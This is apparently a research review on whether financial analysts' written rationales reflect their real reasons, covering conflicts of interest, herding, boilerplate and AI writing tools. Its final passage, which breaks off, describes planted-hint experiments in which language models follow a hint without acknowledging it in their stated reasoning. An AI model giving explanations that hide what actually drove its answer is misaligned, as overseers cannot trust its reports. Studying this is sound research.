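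Kim and Lim treat a broker's reports on a company as one series even if a new analyst takes over, so some of the "next decisions" were made by someone who didn't write the text. This limitation matters more here than it did for measuring information. Xiao and Zang's design avoids it by following the same analyst.

### The reasons that never reach the page

Ke goes further and tries to measure how analysts respond to each kind of information. In slightly simplified notation, the regression is

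$$\text{Revision} = \sum_{k} \lambda_k' X_k + \varepsilon$$

where $X_k$ is a numerical version of what the analyst wrote about topic $k$, such as profitability or management, and $\lambda_k$ describes how the forecast responds to it. Everything else that moved the forecast goes into $\varepsilon$. The estimates are right only if $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the text. Ke interprets this condition as meaning that the text contains all the information about each topic that the analyst responds to.

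Assuming that $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the text presupposes that the written reasons were the real ones, which is the question here. Ke lists pressure from the analyst's employer among the things that $\varepsilon$ may include. If an analyst raises the pump maker's forecast to please the bank that employs them, and writes favorably about the order book to make the new forecast seem justified, then the pressure and the text are correlated. The regression will attribute to the order book a change that the bank caused.

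Ke gives some reasons to trust the text. US rules require analysts to publish only views they hold. Clients also care about the writing. In an *Institutional Investor* survey of what investors consider when they vote for star analysts, written reports ranked fifth and earnings forecasts twelfth. Analysts who want those votes therefore have a motive to explain themselves properly.

Ke also checked whether text predicted errors better for some groups of analysts, on the theory that pressure would vary between them. Neither experience nor working for a large broker made a difference. This check is weak because it would miss pressure that affected all analysts equally. Ke acknowledges that incentives can't be ruled out and leaves to later research whether they distort the text.

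### Do ratings follow from the analyst's own forecasts?

Another approach is to work out which rating the analyst's own numbers would support before considering the text. Suppose an analyst follows the pump maker and a company that makes warehouse robots. A share in either company costs $20.

A textbook method, the residual income model, starts with a company's book value, which is roughly what the shareholders have put in and left in. It then adds the profits that exceed what investors could expect to earn on that money elsewhere:

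$$V_{RI} = B_0 + \sum_{\tau=1}^{5} \frac{E_\tau - rB_{\tau-1}}{(1+r)^\tau} + \frac{E_5 - rB_4}{r(1+r)^5}$$

Here $B$ is book value per share, $E$ is forecast earnings per share and $r$ is the return that investors require. The last term assumes that the fifth year's excess profit continues forever. With a required return of 10%, the pump maker has to earn $1.50 on its book value of $15 before it creates any extra value. If it earns $2.00 next year, its residual income is 50 cents.

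The rule of thumb is much quicker. The PEG ratio divides the share price by forecast earnings, then divides the result by the expected growth rate in percent. A ratio of 1 counts as a fair price, so the implied value is

$$V_{PEG} = E_2 \times g$$

where $E_2$ is forecast earnings two years ahead and $g$ is the growth rate in percent. The table assumes that both companies pay out all their profits, so that book value stays constant.

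| | Pump maker | Robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Book value per share | $15.00 | $4.00 |
| Forecast earnings, next year | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Forecast earnings, year after next | $2.10 | $1.00 |
| Expected yearly growth after that | 5% | 25% |
| Value by residual income | $23.40 | $16.90 |
| Value by PEG | $10.50 | $25.00 |

The residual income model ranks the pump maker above the robot maker, while the PEG ratio ranks them the other way round using the same analyst's forecasts. The PEG ratio leaves out book value and assumes that a company's value doubles when its growth rate doubles.

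In a 2004 study of US companies from 1994 to 1998, Bradshaw found that analysts' ratings rose with the PEG value and, above all, with the forecast of long-term growth. The ratings had either no relation to the residual income value or a negative one. Yet the residual income values, built from the analysts' own earnings forecasts, helped predict which shares would do well over the next year, and the ratings did not. *Do Analysts Practice What They Preach and Should Investors Listen?* (Barniv, Hope and colleagues, 2008) describes these results and repeats the tests on a much larger sample.

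These findings don't show that the analysts' written reasons were false, even though they look like hypocrisy. Bradshaw (2002), in *The use of target prices to justify sell-side analysts' stock recommendations*, examined 103 reports and found evidence that analysts worked out target prices with rules of thumb such as PEG. In Asquith and colleagues' inventory, nearly all leading analysts cited an earnings multiple, and few used discounted cash flow. So the simple method that researchers infer from the ratings is much the same as the one analysts describe in their reports. If an analyst recommends the robot maker because of its PEG ratio and says so in the report, the stated reason is the real one, though it is a poor reason to recommend the stock.

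The better evidence of a mismatch in Bradshaw's earlier study comes from reports without a target price. More than two-thirds of the reports used a target to justify the rating, and higher targets went with better ratings. For reports that gave no target, Bradshaw calculated the target that the rules of thumb would have produced, and it could not justify the rating. Analysts may have left out the target because it would have undermined the rating, which would fit Asquith and colleagues' finding that analysts tend to omit targets when they have little good to report. Bradshaw's study covered only 103 reports, though, so the group without a target was small.

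Researchers can also infer the wrong method, because they have to choose a required return and assume how long excess profits will last, and an analyst may have chosen differently. Ratings may respond to things that neither formula includes. *Analysts stock recommendations earnings growth and risk*, which uses US data from 1995 to 2012, reports that companies with higher forecasts of short-term growth got better ratings, all else being equal.

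A more serious difficulty is that analysts may have chosen their ratings before their growth forecasts. Analysts in Barniv and colleagues' sample expected long-term growth of 18.9% a year in the period up to 1999, when actual annual earnings growth averaged 8.4%. Perhaps they were too optimistic about growth and rated the shares accordingly. But an analyst who had already settled on a buy rating for some other reason would also need a growth forecast to support it. Forecasts and ratings would be correlated in both cases, but in the second the forecast would be part of the justification and would not have influenced the rating.

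There is a hint that analysts don't always use the methods they describe. *Valuation Model Use and the Price Target Performance of Sell-Side Equity Analysts* reports that price targets led to better investment returns when analysts *appeared* to be using residual income instead of PEG. Asquith and colleagues found that the methods analysts described made no difference to accuracy. The studies measure success differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but the difference would be easy to explain if some analysts described one method and used another.

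### Optimistic ratings beside cautious forecasts

An overly positive rating can be sincere if analysts choose to follow companies they like or believe too much of what managers tell them. It can also be strategic, if the analyst knows the rating is too high but wants to please the managers, win business for the bank or persuade people to trade. Analysts tend to give better ratings to companies whose shares their own bank has brought to market, but even these ratings can be sincere, since the analyst's enthusiasm may have encouraged the bank to take on the deal.

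Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separated the two by looking at a second number from the same analyst. Someone who truly expects a company to do well should publish both a high rating and a high earnings forecast. A strategic analyst has reasons to inflate only the rating, because different people respond to the two numbers:

- Small investors took ratings at face value. When an analyst updated a forecast, they tended to buy whether the news in it was good or bad, so a high forecast would gain the analyst little.
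- Large investors allowed for the bias in ratings but acted on the direction of a forecast update. An inflated forecast could damage the analyst's reputation with them.
- Managers liked high ratings, but shortly before an earnings announcement they preferred low forecasts, which they could then beat.

The researchers measured optimism as the distance between an analyst's view and the average of other analysts' current views. They paired each rating with the forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. They then compared "affiliated" analysts, whose bank had recently helped the company issue shares, with unaffiliated ones. To avoid comparing different kinds of people and companies, they included only companies that had recently issued shares and only analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not others.

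Among unaffiliated analysts, those with more optimistic ratings had slightly more optimistic forecasts, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among affiliated analysts, those with more optimistic ratings had significantly more pessimistic forecasts, which is hard to explain by sincere enthusiasm.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar treated the difference between an analyst's optimism in ratings and in forecasts as a sign of strategic distortion, and found it in more than half of analysts. But the rating would be the more optimistic of the two about half the time even if both varied at random around the average, so persistence is better evidence. Analysts who had distorted in this way did so at the next opportunity 62% of the time, compared with 49% for those who hadn't. When the researchers also counted old ratings that analysts had left in place while updating a forecast, the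 figures were 75% and 34%. Unaffiliated analysts with a history of distortion were about as likely to repeat it as affiliated ones, so checking only for the known conflict of interest would miss some cases.

The pattern could also persist for a sincere reason. An analyst might believe for a long time that a company faces a bad year followed by many good ones, and so honestly pair a low annual forecast with a buy rating. This possibility weakens the case against any single analyst, but it doesn't explain why the same analysts showed the pattern when their bank had a deal with the company.

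The study uses only ratings and forecasts, so it doesn't show which of them the text supports. Presumably it is the rating, since a report has to persuade readers to follow its advice. If so, we would expect roughly Xiao and Zang's combination of favourable words and a low forecast from a strategic analyst, but also from an honest one who couldn't yet put a number on good news. Comparing the words of Malmendier and Shanthikumar's persistent distorters with those of other analysts could help to distinguish these two explanations.

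### What clients may hear in private

*Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) compares public ratings with the trades of fund managers connected to the analyst. The paper's theory is that an analyst gives the same favourable rating to some excellent shares and some fairly poor ones, then tells favoured clients which are which, and the clients buy the good ones and sell the poor ones to investors who have seen only the rating.

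The whispers weren't recorded, so the researchers tried to infer them, starting with positive ratings that coincided with sales by connected managers. These coincidences alone are weak evidence, because fund managers sell shares for many reasons. Two further findings narrow the possible explanations. The managers were more likely to vote for an analyst in star-analyst competitions if the analyst's buy ratings had more often coincided with their own sales. Also, among shares with positive ratings, those that the voting managers bought later did better than those they sold.

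The votes are the more persuasive evidence. If a manager simply disagreed with an analyst's buy ratings and sold, it would be strange to then vote for that analyst. But a manager might value the analyst's detailed knowledge of an industry, draw different conclusions from it and vote out of gratitude. The sales would be profitable in that case too, without any private tip from the analyst.

Some readers may be able to infer part of an analyst's hidden view from the report. In *Soft Information for Sale*, also on the HKUST page, Xiao and Zang found that institutions traded profitably on the tone of reports, while retail investors did not. Brokers' top clients traded on it more aggressively and made more money. Xiao and Zang think these clients get context from the analyst that never appears in writing, which would mean that a rationale carries more information for readers who can also talk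 to its author.

### What analysts admit

For *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent questionnaires to 3,341 analysts, received 365 replies and interviewed 18 of those who answered. The analysts rated industry knowledge as the most important input to both their forecasts and their recommendations. They also said they relied on earnings multiples and PEG more than on residual income models, which supports Bradshaw's inference about their methods.

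The survey asked whether the managers of their research departments had pressed them to change their numbers.

| | Pressure to go lower | Pressure to go higher |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast | 24% | 17% |
| Recommendation | 15% | 24% |

The pressure was usually to raise ratings and lower forecasts, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar's theory predicts. Each analyst answered about only one of the two, so the rows describe different people. Analysts gain nothing by admitting to this, so the true figures could well be higher. But the survey measured only whether analysts felt pressure, so it can't show how many ratings changed as a result.

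Analysts also reported that private phone calls were their most useful form of direct contact with senior managers, more useful than public earnings calls. This suggests that some of what influences their ratings is hard to find in their written reports. For example, an analyst worried by a finance director's hesitation on the phone will probably write about profit margins rather than the hesitation.

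Other answers are harder to trust. Analysts thought the most likely result of publishing a rating or forecast well below everyone else's was more credibility with clients, and they didn't expect lower pay or fewer promotions. They may be right, but this is also what they would like to be true. Only 10.9% of those contacted replied, and Brown and colleagues warn that people give answers that make them look good. Even candid answers can be wrong, since people in experiments that Wang cites sincerely explained choices they hadn't made.

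Private messages avoid some of these problems, because analysts wrote them to colleagues at the time and not to researchers afterwards. In 2002 New York's attorney general published e-mails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch disparaged internet shares that the firm was recommending to the public. The Global Research Analyst Settlement between regulators and ten of the largest US investment firms took effect in April 2003. According to Barniv and colleagues, the settlement disclosed that analysts had published positive views that conflicted with their own negative ones, allegedly to help win investment-banking business.

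An e-mail like this is about the closest thing analysts have to an AI trading agent's private notes. It is strong evidence that a particular published view was insincere, but weak evidence about analysts in general. Investigators were looking for contradictions at firms they already suspected, and they had no reason to publish messages in which analysts agreed with their own reports.

E-mails can also fail to reveal the mismatch that matters most to a reader. Ke quotes Andrew Ceresney, a former head of enforcement at the SEC: "Analysts simply cannot express one view publicly and the opposite view privately." The pump analyst with the hopeful bank may not have done this. If the analyst sincerely thinks the share is a buy, no message contradicts the report, even though the rating doesn't depend on the stated reason.

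### When the incentives changed

Researchers can detect that case only if the incentive changes while the companies and analysts stay roughly the same. US regulators changed the incentive between 2000 and 2003. Regulation Fair Disclosure, from October 2000, stopped companies from giving information privately to selected analysts. New rules and the settlement then restricted contact between analysts and their employers' investment bankers.

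Before these rules, analysts were 40% more likely to publish an optimistic rating if the company had recently issued shares, according to Kadan and colleagues, as summarised by Barniv and colleagues. The probability rose by a further 12% if the analyst's own employer had handled the issue. Both effects disappeared after the rules took effect. If the rules were responsible, the prospect of banking business had influenced analysts' ratings, and analysts probably wouldn't have listed it among their reasons for buying.

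Barniv and colleagues compared 2000–2002 with 2003–2005 to see whether the conflict between ratings and forecasts had changed in a similar way. The share of buy and strong buy ratings fell from 57.2% to 42.1%, and the negative relation between ratings and residual income values disappeared under one version of the model and became positive under the other. Most of the improvement came with the later rules on investment banking, not with Regulation Fair Disclosure. Separating analysts from the bankers would probably not have helped if analysts had neglected their own forecasts only because they liked simple methods. But the link between ratings and PEG values grew stronger over the whole period, so the preference for rules of thumb seems to have been real as well.

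The timing makes both results less certain. Technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and the hardest hit were often fast-growing companies that had recently gone public. Analysts who had recommended them might have become more careful about growth forecasts and new issues even if regulators had done nothing.

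## Herding and boilerplate in analysts' work, before and after AI writing tools

Analysts might leave the influence of other analysts out of their reports, as well as that of investment bankers. An analyst may rate a share a buy because everyone else does, and then write an argument to support the rating. If analysts also reuse one another's arguments, or their own from last quarter, a reader who has seen one report learns little from the next.

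### Imitation or the same news?

Suppose the water utility cancels its contract with the pump maker, and five analysts downgrade the company within a week. Four of them may have copied the first, or all five may have read the same announcement. Only copying is herding, but the ratings look the same in both cases.

Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, found that an analyst's recommendation influenced those of the next two analysts. Welch traced this to short-lived information in the most recent revisions, so the later analysts may have had good reason to respond. New recommendations also tended to move towards the consensus, the average of analysts' current ratings, but no more strongly when the consensus correctly predicted the share price. If analysts had moved towards the consensus because their own evidence agreed with it, the tendency should have been stronger when it was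 right. Welch concluded that they were following it on little information. The consensus also had more influence when the market was doing well, so the many buy ratings in a boom may represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to.

Welch couldn't see what news the analysts had received, and acknowledged that the influence of recent revisions might be a common response to the same information. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, tried to solve this problem by looking at how investors react. In their model, an analyst who changes a rating receives

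$$\text{Pay} = \alpha + \beta D - \gamma(1-D) - \delta\,(R-\bar{R})^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is basic pay, and $D$ is 1 if the share price then moves in the direction of the change and 0 otherwise. The analyst gains $\beta$ for being right and loses $\gamma$ for being wrong. $R$ is the new rating and $\bar{R}$ is the average of the other analysts' ratings. If $\delta$ is positive, analysts lose pay for differing from their colleagues, so they need strong evidence to move away from the consensus and only weak evidence to move towards it. Investors who understand this should react more to a move away than to a move towards it. If $\delta$ is zero, the consensus should make no difference to their reaction. If $\delta$ is negative, because analysts want to stand out, investors should react less to a move away.

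To test this, Jegadeesh and Kim scored ratings from 1 for a strong sell to 5 for a strong buy and estimated

$$AR = a + b\,I + c\,(R-\bar{R}) + e$$

where $AR$ is the abnormal return and $I$ is 1 for an upgrade and −1 for a downgrade. They used 49,255 one-step changes in ratings from 1993 to 2005. On the day of the change, $b$ was 2.05 and $c$ was 0.75, both in percentage points. Suppose an analyst upgrades the pump maker from hold (3) to buy (4). If the other analysts average 3, the upgrade takes this one away from the crowd, and the expected return is about 2.8%, leaving aside the constant $a$. If the others average 4.5, the same upgrade brings the analyst closer to them, and the expected return is only about 1.7%.

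The coefficient $c$ was 0.90 higher for downgrades than for upgrades, which suggests analysts were more reluctant to stand out with bad news. Analysts at large brokers appeared to herd more than those at small ones, but experience made no difference. Herding was weaker where analysts already disagreed widely, presumably because one more unusual opinion would attract less notice.

Investors seem to have immediately allowed for herding, since the estimates of $c$ over two and six months were close to the first-day estimate. This kind of herding need not mislead readers about the share, but it leaves them with less information than the analyst had.

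Under this test, an analyst who is merely slow can look like one who copies. Suppose four analysts downgrade the pump maker on the day the contract ends, and a fifth, who has been busy with other companies, downgrades it three weeks later. The late downgrade moves towards the consensus and hardly affects the price, but the fifth analyst may not have copied anyone. Jegadeesh and Kim got similar results from changes made at least five days after any other analyst's, but the late downgrade would still count as herding under that check.

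### Forecasts that overshoot

Earnings forecasts allow a test that doesn't depend on investors' reactions, because companies eventually report what they earned. Early studies found that forecasts clustered around the consensus and concluded that analysts herd, but analysts working from the same information would also make similar forecasts.

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests for herding in a way that allows for shared information. An honest forecast should turn out too high about as often as too low, whatever other people expect. A forecaster who herds will lower a high forecast towards the consensus, so actual earnings will usually exceed it. A forecaster who exaggerates will tend to forecast too high in such cases.

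In the earlier example of the pump maker, everyone expects earnings of $2.00 a share, the analyst's private signal is $3.00, and the two are equally precise. If each has a standard deviation of $1.00, the chances are as follows.

| Forecast | How the analyst arrived at it | Chance that earnings are higher |
|---|---|---|
| $2.25 | Shaded towards the consensus | 64% |
| $2.50 | Honest | 50% |
| $2.62 | Exaggerated to stand out | 43% |

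Shared information brings honest forecasts closer together, but it doesn't make earnings fall on one side of those forecasts more often than the other. An industry-wide slump would make nearly every forecast too high. Forecasts above the consensus would then look as if analysts had pushed them away from it, and forecasts below would look as if analysts had pulled them toward it. These errors roughly cancel when researchers average the two groups. Bernhardt and colleagues also designed the test to withstand general optimism or pessimism among analysts.

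Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite of herding, which they call anti-herding. Forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high and forecasts below it too low, so analysts were exaggerating in the direction of their private information. They may have wanted to stand out, or they may have overrated their own evidence, which Banerjee and colleagues' model of wishful thinking allows for.

The conflict with Jegadeesh and Kim is smaller than it looks, because the two teams studied different decisions, earnings forecasts and ratings. An analyst can exaggerate a forecast by two cents, but a rating moves in whole steps, and a lone "sell" stands out. A forecast can also be checked against a definite result within months or a few years, and the analyst who comes closest can advertise it, whereas a rating has no such clear test. In theory, forecasters exaggerate when they compete to be closest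 and become cautious when they worry about looking wrong alone, so the same analyst might exaggerate forecasts and herd on ratings.

Bernhardt and colleagues compared forecasts with actual outcomes, while Jegadeesh and Kim inferred analysts' behaviour from what investors apparently thought of it. The evidence against herding in forecasts is therefore firmer than the evidence for herding in ratings.

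Neither test covers the written reasons. An analyst who follows other analysts on a rating might still give an original argument for it, and a bold forecast might come with only boilerplate to support it.

### Measuring repetition and detail

Researchers who want to know how much a text repeats usually start by counting words. Suppose the pump analyst wrote the first of these sentences last quarter and the second this quarter:

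- We expect orders from utilities to rise.
- We expect orders from Northern Water to rise 12%.

Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts, $u$ and $v$, and calculates

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common. These sentences have seven and nine words and share six, so the score is $6/(\sqrt{7}\times\sqrt{9}) \approx 0.76$. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts, here $6/10 = 0.6$.

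Neither formula accounts for meaning. If the analyst had kept the first sentence and changed only "rise" to "fall", the cosine similarity would be 0.86, so reversing the forecast would count as a smaller change than naming the customer.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured a different property, specificity. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates in a text, then divided the total by the number of words. The first sentence about the pump maker scores zero. The second has a name and a percentage in nine words, so it scores 2/9, or 0.22. A moderation notice that cites only "our community standards" would also score zero. To check the measure, they asked accounting students to score a sample of texts by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

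Hope and colleagues scored how specific American companies were in the risk sections of their annual reports, which critics often dismiss as boilerplate. Share prices moved more, up or down, when companies filed reports with more specific risk sections. To test whether some companies are both more specific and more volatile for other reasons, Hope and colleagues compared the scores of risk sections filed in 2006 with price moves in 2001–2004, before companies had to publish such sections. They found no relation, which makes it more likely that investors were reacting to the text.

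Vague filings may also make analysts' work worse. Morgan Stanley's analysts published an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each share as well as their main one. A wide gap between the two should mean the price could end up far from the main estimate, but the gap was a reliable guide only for companies with more specific risk sections.

Specificity still doesn't show whether a detail is true or affected the decision. The analyst whose bank hopes to handle the pump maker's next share issue could score very well by naming the utility, the contract's value and its expiry date.

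### When a familiar sentence changes

A sentence that a company repeats every year tells regular readers very little, but they can learn something if the company rewrites it. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2015) tested this in *Lazy Prices*, using American companies' own annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 rather than analysts' reports. They scored each filing for similarity to an earlier one, using cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and two measures based on counting edits, and found that most companies changed little.

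Companies that made large changes to their wording went on to do worse. A strategy of buying shares in companies whose wording stayed the same, and betting against those whose wording changed, earned abnormal returns of 0.3% to 0.6% a month over the following year. The gains continued for up to 18 months and didn't reverse, so a brief overreaction probably doesn't explain them. Changes to the risk section gave the largest return, 1.88% a month, but that figure is less certain (t-statistic 2.76) than the strongest of the broader results (4.44).

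One of their examples is NetApp, which makes data storage equipment. Its 2010 annual report warned that failure to comply with US government rules could lead to fines. In June 2011 the company printed almost the same warning but extended it to failures "by us or our reseller partners". About six months later, news broke that the Syrian government had obtained NetApp equipment for surveillance through an Italian reseller, despite sanctions. By then, NetApp's shares had fallen 20% since the June filing. Share prices in general also fell that summer, so the new wording doesn't explain the whole drop.

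Cohen and colleagues think investors missed such changes because companies print last year's figures beside this year's but don't do the same with text. A reader has to find the old document and compare the two. But a similarity score from a single pair of filings can't show why the wording changed. Companies that hired outside lawyers produced filings that were more alike from year to year, so a difference in wording may partly reflect who drafted the document.

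Boilerplate can carry information when an analyst drops it. If the pump analyst has written "the rating depends on the water utility's contract" in eight consecutive reports, the eighth adds almost nothing for a reader of the seventh. But a ninth report without that sentence might be the first sign that the contract is in trouble. A tester who deletes every stock phrase before scoring the text would miss that signal. It would be better to include the previous report among the facts the reader already knows, then see what the new one adds.

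### How much do analysts repeat?

Few studies directly examine repeated wording in analysts' reports. Lv and Ke both analysed the wording of very large numbers of reports, but neither set out to measure how much of each report the analyst had carried over from the previous one.

Palmer, Eickhoff and Muntermann (2018), in *Detecting herding behavior using topic mining*, looked for copying between analysts. They collected about 140,000 reports on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and analysed those from 2003 to 2015. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, and describes each document as a mixture of them, such as 40% credit and 20% costs. They calculated the cosine similarity between the mixtures. To allow for subjects that any analyst would cover, they also analysed transcripts of the companies' calls with analysts.

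The reports were unusually alike from 2008 to 2010, during and after the financial crisis, and Palmer and colleagues interpret this as herding. But this evidence has the same weakness as a count of downgrades, because every analyst had good reason to write about credit in 2008, including credit problems that managers preferred not to bring up on a call. Two reports with the same mixture of topics can also reach opposite conclusions, so similar topics don't show that analysts shared an opinion.

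In *How do analysts gather information about the firms they follow*, Allee and Do (2022) measured repetition in analysts' questions on earnings calls. They compared each analyst's questions with those of other analysts on the same call, with the analyst's own earlier questions, and with the managers' prepared remarks. The analyst's experience and workload and the size of the broker were all related to how unusual the questions were. Applied to written reports, the same comparisons would show whether an analyst copies colleagues, recycles old text or paraphrases the company.

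### Richer reports after FactSet's AI launch

Detail used to take effort, so a report with many sources and charts was at least a sign that somebody had done some work. AI tools make that sign less reliable. If an analyst can add ten sources with a few clicks, readers can no longer assume that the analyst thought about them.

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied what happened after FactSet, a financial data company, launched an AI tool called Mercury in December 2023. Subscribers could ask it questions in ordinary language and have it draw charts, at no extra charge. Xue and colleagues couldn't see who used Mercury, so they relied on which reports cited FactSet as a source. They estimated the effect as a difference between two changes:

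$$(\text{FactSet}_{\text{after}} - \text{FactSet}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Other}_{\text{after}} - \text{Other}_{\text{before}})$$

where each term is the average for reports that did or did not cite FactSet, before or after the launch. The second bracket removes whatever was changing for everyone. The full regression also adjusts for differences between analysts, brokers and companies. It uses 46,853 cases, each a report matched to a company, from January 2022 to October 2024.

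| | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Distinct information sources | +26% |
| Topics covered | +24% |
| Analytical methods | +21% |
| Accuracy relative to other analysts | −0.157 standard deviations |
| Abnormal trading volume around the report | −21% |

An earlier version of the paper by Xue and colleagues reported larger effects: 40% more sources, 34% broader coverage, 25% more use of advanced methods and a 59% rise in forecast errors. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but their size evidently depends a good deal on the method.

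Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for at least two companies on the same day. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet also had a more conflicting mix of good and bad signs. Xue and colleagues argue that the tool supplied information faster than busy analysts could absorb it.

To test this explanation, they trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from signals in the reports, the company's accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall after the launch, even for the busiest analysts. This supports their explanation, but the model was trained partly on data from years after those it was tested on, which no analyst could have had.

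None of this establishes that the richer text held more information. An LLM counted the sources, topics and methods, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more information. A report that adds a chart of interest rates gains a source and a topic, but its readers probably already knew the interest rate. Controlling for length also shrank the gains in richness somewhat, which is consistent with some of the extra variety coming from writing more.

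Xue and colleagues checked whether the signs in the reports still predicted the next year's earnings. The balance of good and bad signs predicted them about as well as before, with no significant change. This result is reassuring about invented or misleading material, but the test only measures the quality of the average sign. The additional sources could have been accurate without adding any information to the original ones.

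The text might have become more useful alongside the forecast without improving. If the forecast gets worse and the text stays equally good, a client could correct more of the forecast's errors by reading about conflicting evidence that the analyst failed to weigh properly. The machine-learning model can't show how much of this gain came from the text, because it also used accounts and other forecasts.

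Within each report, the writing didn't become more repetitive, as measured by the number of different words divided by the total number of words. But if Mercury gave twenty analysts the same well-written paragraph about pump demand, each report could still score well, even though the twenty copies together would contain only one paragraph's worth of information. To detect that, researchers would have to compare reports by different analysts before and after the launch, as Palmer and colleagues did for the financial crisis.

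Lower trading volume could mean that investors learned less, but investors also trade less when a report leaves them in closer agreement. The earlier and later reports also may not be comparable, because the proportion citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later group includes reports by new users. Xue and colleagues found no similar effects for other data companies' platforms, which makes a general trend an unlikely explanation, but they acknowledge that analysts chose whether to use FactSet.

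Evidence from Italy points the other way on accuracy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, analysts there issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and accuracy fell. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mostly saved analysts time on routine tasks, while Mercury gave them more to read. That is plausible, and it would mean that an AI tool's effect on a report depends on whether the tool frees the writer's attention or uses it up.

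### Articles on Seeking Alpha

Seeking Alpha is a website that publishes investors' articles about shares after editors review them. The contributors aren't brokers' analysts, but their articles are similar in form to analysts' reports. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the proportion of articles that detection software classed as AI-assisted rose from about 1.6% to 13.5%. It fell steeply after the site began to enforce a rule against AI writing in 2023.

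Bradshaw and three co-authors used this rise and fall to study about 76,000 articles. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises the results. Trading volume rose 15.6% from the ten minutes before a human-written article appeared to the ten minutes after, and 8.0% for AI-assisted articles. AI-assisted articles also drew fewer comments, and editors were less likely to feature them. AI-assisted articles by contributors with at least 18 months' experience on the site got stronger reactions than those by newcomers, so some of the difference may come from who was writing.

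On this evidence, investors learned less from AI text. But trading in the first ten minutes measures how readers reacted to an article, and readers who recognised ChatGPT's style may have stopped reading before they reached anything useful.

Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* that the tone of AI-generated articles on Seeking Alpha predicted returns, while the tone of other articles did not. A highly favourable AI-generated article preceded a gain of about 0.35% over the next week, with no later reversal. Readers' comments also became about 10% less divided in the ten days after an AI-generated article.

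The two results can both be right. The tone of a human-written article may fail to predict next week's return because investors have already acted on it. If investors ignore an article that contains real information, the price will barely move at first and adjust later, so a weak first reaction is poor evidence that the text contained no information.

The choice of companies probably matters too. Authors were 22% more likely to use AI when they wrote about a company for the first time in six months, and they used it more where news and analyst coverage were scarce. In Bradshaw and co-authors' study, those who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and the share of companies with any coverage rose from about 40% to 47% at the peak. An article that merely organises public facts adds little about Microsoft but might add something about a pump maker that nobody else has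 written about, because readers know less about it to begin with.

Hirshleifer and colleagues found a very different pattern on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum with no editors, whose users favor risky trades. People used AI more after other small investors had been buying heavily. The tone of an AI-generated post predicted the tone of the comments below it, and more trading and sharper price swings followed. The text appears to have been persuasive without making small investors' trades any better at predicting returns. The same tools can therefore accompany better-informed trading in one place and speculation in another, though these are only associations because people chose when to use AI.

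### AI investment and bolder forecasts

Some researchers compare brokers that invest more in AI with those that invest less, rather than comparing individual reports. In *Beyond Automation*, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found that analysts at investment banks with more AI investment published forecasts sooner after companies' annual reports came out. Their forecasts were also better and bolder, especially where private information was more important and easier for analysts to get. These analysts took part in more earnings calls and began to cover new companies and industries. The results were consistent with this when Morgan Stanley gave its analysts AskResearchGPT, an in-house AI research assistant.

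Shanthikumar and Yoo conclude that AI took over some of the work on public documents and that analysts used the time saved to gather information others didn't have. If so, AI made analysts' work less alike. Bolder forecasts alone wouldn't show this, because Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts were already moving too far from the consensus, but the improvement in quality makes the explanation credible. *AI-powered Analysts* similarly reports that forecasts were more accurate at brokers with more AI, and that their revisions were more informative to the market. It attributes part of the gain to less fatigue, whereas the FactSet study found that tired or overloaded analysts did worse.

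Brokers that can afford to invest heavily in AI may also hire better analysts and have better access to managers, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a sudden launch or ban. They also concern forecasts, not the written reasons for them. A report can contain a bold, accurate forecast and a page of machine-written boilerplate, and a reader would then be right to value the forecast and skip the reasons.

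Investors now have AI tools too, which makes it harder for analysts to tell them something new. Before ChatGPT existed, Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that competition from outside AI technologies reduced the novelty of analysts' research and, with it, their pay. The analysts most exposed to big data shifted their effort towards soft skills or left the profession, and the accurate ones were disproportionately likely to leave.

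## Experiments on whether a model's explanation predicts its behaviour

Researchers can change a fact in a language model's input, rerun the model, and check whether its original explanation would have led a reader to expect the new result. They can't do this with an analyst. Teams that have run these experiments disagree about how much the explanations help, largely because they tested very different cases.

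### Planted hints

The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues added a bias to their questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The bias swayed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it. The test now usually goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
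3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

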